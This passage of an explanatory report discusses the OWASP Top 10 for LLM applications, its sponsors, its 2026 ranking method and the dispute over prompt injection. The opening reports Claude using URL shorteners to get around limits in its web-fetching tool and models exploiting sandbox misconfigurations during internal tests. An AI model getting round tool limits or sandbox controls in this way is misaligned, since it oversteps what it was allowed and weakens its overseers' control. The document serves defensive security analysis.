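- It used URL shorteners to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It found that the cases had minimal real-world impact and considered them much less severe than cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September.

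OWASP's three causes fit these cases fairly well. An agent that only needs to read web pages does not need to submit forms, and one that needs to submit them can ask for approval first. The URL shorteners show that a restriction built into a tool may still fail. A short link hides its destination, so a tool that blocks certain sites has to check the final address as well as the link.

Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. Like taking the refund function away from the support agent, this works however the model behaves. However, evaluations without the live web are a less realistic test of agents that will use it. The restriction also covers only evaluations, while some of the unintended actions happened during Anthropic's ordinary internal use of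 Claude.

In August, Anthropic blamed both its operational security and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend) for incidents earlier in the summer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also searched records of recent evaluations for escapes from its sandbox, the isolated environment where it runs tests, and found no case in which a model running inside its sandbox tooling broke out to reach forbidden outside resources. Models did exploit mistakes in how staff had configured the sandbox, but none of these incidents compromised an outside system. A model that does not exploit such mistakes is therefore a useful second defence.

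## How did industry receive the list, and do recorded incidents support it?

Security companies and industry groups widely adopted the list, and many now organise guidance, training and products around it. But many of the companies that praise it also sponsor the project or sell protection against the risks it ranks, so their praise is weak evidence of its quality. The 2026 edition provides a better test because OWASP compared its contributors' votes with records of actual incidents. The votes and records match on several risks but differ sharply on prompt injection, which OWASP kept in first place.

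### Adoption outside OWASP

OWASP reported that the 2026 edition passed 10,000 downloads in its first 48 hours. That shows strong interest, but it doesn't measure how many readers then changed an application.

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry group that publishes guidance on cloud security, has matched the list to its own recommendations. *The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs* (Rempe, 2025) covers all ten entries of the 2025 edition. For excessive agency, the CSA's recommendations include bounded tasks, pre-approved capabilities and human checkpoints, which are close to OWASP's advice.

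The match is less close for improper output handling. The CSA advises treating output as untrusted, but the checks it lists are for invented facts, bias and toxic language. None of them would stop cross-site scripting, so a company that relied only on the CSA's summary could believe it had dealt with this entry and still be exposed.

The list has also reached people who teach and write for developers. *Securing the LLM Stack*, a session from the engineers' association IEEE, has the same title as Santos's 2024 post. It introduces the list as the counterpart of OWASP's "vendor-neutral" list for the web. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* explains the list to Python programmers.

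There is less evidence that public bodies use the list. In 2024 OWASP said its experts were collaborating with NIST, MITRE, the CSA and the standards organisation ISO. An appendix to the 2026 edition maps the ten risks to nine other frameworks, including two from NIST. The mapping helps companies that already follow NIST's guidance find the matching OWASP entries, but OWASP produced it, so it does not show that NIST has adopted the list.

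### Sponsors and products

OWASP opened a sponsorship programme when it announced the 2025 edition. The first eleven sponsors included Palo Alto Networks, Snyk and Synack. OWASP (2025) announced nine more the following April, and another four joined in September 2026. The money supports research, guidance and education. OWASP also told potential sponsors that taking part would enhance their "reputation as a thought leader".

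Many of the published endorsements come from these companies. In OWASP's *Pangea*, the chief executive of Pangea, an inaugural sponsor, calls the list "an industry standard". In an article published by the Cloud Security Alliance, a Synack director calls the list a critical resource for ethical hackers. Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security, a 2026 sponsor, says OWASP's research was one of the only resources available when he started looking into the security of agents.

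Vendors also use the list to sell products. Trend Micro's *Stay Ahead of AI Threats* presents the company's Vision One platform as a way to address the listed vulnerabilities. *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* (Meiri, 2026) includes Akamai's Firewall for AI among the key takeaways from the new edition. Some of the press coverage has ties to the project, since SC Media produced its article on the 2026 edition in partnership with OWASP.

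In Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Warns of Growing Data Exposure Risk from AI*, Wilson recalls that this market had a handful of open-source tools and almost no commercial ones when work on the list began in spring 2023. By late 2024, Wilson saw a "healthy and growing landscape" of both. Wilson also works in the industry, as chief AI and product officer at the security company Exabeam.

None of this shows that sponsors influenced the rankings. A shared list can help buyers compare products, but a vendor can match a product to an entry without showing how well the product stops the attack, so buyers still need test results.

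### Cisco's use of the list

Cisco's endorsement of the LLM list came from Anand Raghavan, its vice president of engineering for AI platforms, not from Santos. In OWASP's *Industry Recognition*, Raghavan says Cisco is proud to contribute to projects like the Top 10. He also recommends OWASP's guide to security products for finding protection against the listed risks. Cisco also had a commercial interest, because OWASP's site has pages for Cisco products, such as *Cisco AI Runtime* (2024).

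Cisco's staff use the list in presentations, but not always accurately. A slide in *Reduce the Risk of AI Investments with Cisco AI Defense* (O'Brien and Colmere, 2025) shows the 2025 categories but puts "Model Denial of Service", a category from the 2023 edition, in fourth place. It leaves out data and model poisoning, which is fourth in the 2025 edition. It also covers denial of service twice, because OWASP had made that risk part of unbounded consumption, which the slide correctly puts tenth. A later slide has all ten right.

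O'Brien (2025) repeats the mistake in *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Generative AI*, but McPhee (2026) gives the correct order in *A HAL 9000 Survival Guide*. All three presentations use the list to introduce the dangers of AI before turning to Cisco's AI Defense product. According to both O'Brien's solo talk and McPhee's, the product's guardrails map directly to standards from OWASP, NIST and MITRE.

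### How OWASP ranked the 2026 risks

Contributors used their judgement to order the entries in the first two editions. For the 2026 edition, the project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI, Wilson told ReversingLabs. It used classifiers to identify the 6,639 records (86%) with enough detail to sort. Wilson said this was the first time the project had enough incident data to influence the list.

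The vote still counted for three-quarters of the result and the incidents for one-quarter. The project leaders did not want one unusual year of data to override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. They considered one-quarter enough to move an entry when the vote and the incident data differed widely.

Under this weighting, a risk with few incidents can still rank first. In the following example, each risk has two invented scores out of 100, one for votes and one for incidents.

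| Risk | Vote score | Incident score | Result with votes at 75% | Result with votes at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 10 | 73.75 | 52.5 |
| B | 60 | 90 | 67.5 | 75 |
| C | 40 | 100 | 55 | 70 |

Risk A scores 0.75 × 95 + 0.25 × 10 = 73.75, which puts it first even though it has by far the fewest incidents. The ranking can depend as much on the weights as on the data, since Risk A would come last if votes and incidents counted equally.

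OWASP probably combined scores like these rather than averaging each risk's two positions. Prompt injection came first in the vote but outside the top ten on incidents, so its weighted average position would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure finished second overall, and Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that votes and incidents fully agree on it. If it was second on both measures, its average would be 2, putting it first overall.

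### Rankings across the three editions

The four risks covered in the earlier sections have moved in different directions:

| Risk | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Insecure or improper output handling | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Training data poisoning, later data and model poisoning | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Excessive agency | 8 | 6 | 3 |

Some press reports give a different order for 2026. A table in Cyber Security News puts output handling sixth and poisoning fourth, although the article's text says output handling fell to tenth. SC Media, Invicti and Real Python all give the order used here.

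Excessive agency rose as more applications began to act through tools. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most LLM applications were simple chat interfaces or single-step tools when the list was new, but that agents with memory and file access had become normal by 2026.

Output handling's lower rank does not mean that developers have solved the problem. Advait Patel, who created OWASP's DockSec tool, described the drop as "a relative move on a crowded list". In 2026, OWASP widened the entry to include programs that automatically load outside content named in a model's reply, as the mail program does in the earlier example of the leaking email. Developers whose applications display model output still have reason to take the risk seriously.

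### The dispute over prompt injection

Prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten if OWASP had ranked the risks by incidents alone. OWASP's explanation, quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, is that "teams fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks appear in a public database. On this view, the incident record understates the danger.

This could be true, but Wilson told ReversingLabs that people now regard prompt injection as being as unavoidable as death and taxes, and that attackers are improving their methods faster than models are learning to detect them. If he is right, the low count is better explained by defences that limit the damage than by defences that block injection. An injection may succeed but leave little to report if the model has no access to anything valuable.

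The explanation also has to account for other risks that companies work hard to prevent. For leaks of sensitive data, for example, the vote and the incident record agree closely. This may be because leaks are easier to notice. A customer whose records appear online has a reason to complain, while the hidden instruction that caused the leak may never be discovered.

Some injections may therefore be recorded under another category. In the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, prompt injection led to the disclosure of sensitive information. If a classifier gives such a case only one label and bases it on the harm, the case is not counted as prompt injection.

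Another possibility is that practitioners overrate prompt injection. It is the best-known weakness of language models and easy to demonstrate, which may make it seem more common than it is. OWASP's explanation protects the ranking from contrary evidence, since a high incident count would have supported first place and OWASP takes a low count as a sign of good defences.

### What would test OWASP's explanation

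Records of attempted attacks would help more than records of successful ones in testing whether defences are keeping prompt injection out of the incident databases. If they are, companies should see many attempts, and poorly defended applications should suffer far more successful attacks than well-defended ones. If attempts were rare everywhere, that explanation would be wrong.

Researchers could also run the same attacks against two copies of an application, one with its defences removed. This would not depend on companies admitting to breaches, but it would measure how well the defences work, not how often real attackers try.

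Newer forms of injection could also help test whether defences explain the low count. Invicti describes instructions hidden in images, audio and video as mostly undefended, so if defences are the reason, these attacks should succeed more often than attacks through ordinary text. A lack of incidents would be harder to interpret, because attackers may not have tried these methods much yet.

The easiest test would use data OWASP already has. Two people could independently label a sample of the 6,639 incidents, recording the cause and harm of each separately. If injection caused many of the leaks and unwanted actions, the way OWASP sorted the incidents would explain much of the gap.

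### Problems with the incident data

OWASP uses both vulnerability databases, which list flaws in products, including flaws nobody has exploited, and databases of AI harms, which list events that affected people. Vulnerability databases would rarely include a chatbot's false answer, so the ranking of misinformation depends heavily on how many harm records OWASP collected. If each record counts once, an unexploited software flaw also counts as much as a serious breach.

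The public dataset *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* (2026) contained 7,725 entries in June 2026, labelled with the categories of OWASP's 2025 edition. The total is close to OWASP's 7,714, and both collections draw on public vulnerability databases and records of AI harms. According to its documentation, the dataset also uses incident roundups from the OWASP GenAI Security Project, though this does not show that OWASP used the dataset for its ranking. The dataset uses the word "incident" broadly, to cover real attacks, disclosed vulnerabilities and researchers' demonstrations. It also has an entry for each test in garak, a program that scans language models for weaknesses, so counting entries by category would partly measure what researchers chose to test.

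The dataset has two useful features for studying the dispute. An incident can have several OWASP categories, so a case like EchoLeak can count as both injection and disclosure. Each entry also shows how carefully someone has checked it, so researchers can leave out entries that only software has processed.

Despite these problems, the incident data gave OWASP a reason to reconsider misinformation. Practitioners ranked it near the bottom in their vote, but it was near the top in recorded incidents. It rose only from ninth to seventh because the vote counted for most of the ranking. Invicti suspects seventh is still too low, since false output can now trigger actions as well as mislead a reader. In its example, a coding assistant reports a serious vulnerability that does not exist, and an engineer spends three hours investigating it.

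### Criticism of the list's advice

In 2026, OWASP mainly recommends assuming that the model will be fooled and building the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks. Santos takes the same approach in his recent posts for Cisco. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells software for managing logins and access, told ReversingLabs that the advice is sound because permissions can be predictable even when a model is not.

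Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disagrees with the high ranking of excessive agency. He argues that AI systems need considerable freedom to find and repair their own security flaws, so restricting them could make them less secure. He accepts in principle the advice to contain damage, but expects companies to respond by adding more approval steps. He thinks this will fail because an agent behaves slightly differently each time it runs and nobody can approve its behaviour in advance. He would put the effort into detecting failures quickly and helping the system adapt.

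His criticism is stronger against approval steps than against limits on access. A company does not need to predict what an agent will do in order to give it an account that cannot issue refunds. OWASP's advice also does not rule out the repairs he has in mind, since an agent whose job is to repair software needs permission to change it. Faster detection would help alongside these limits, but it cannot recover private data that an agent has already sent to an attacker.
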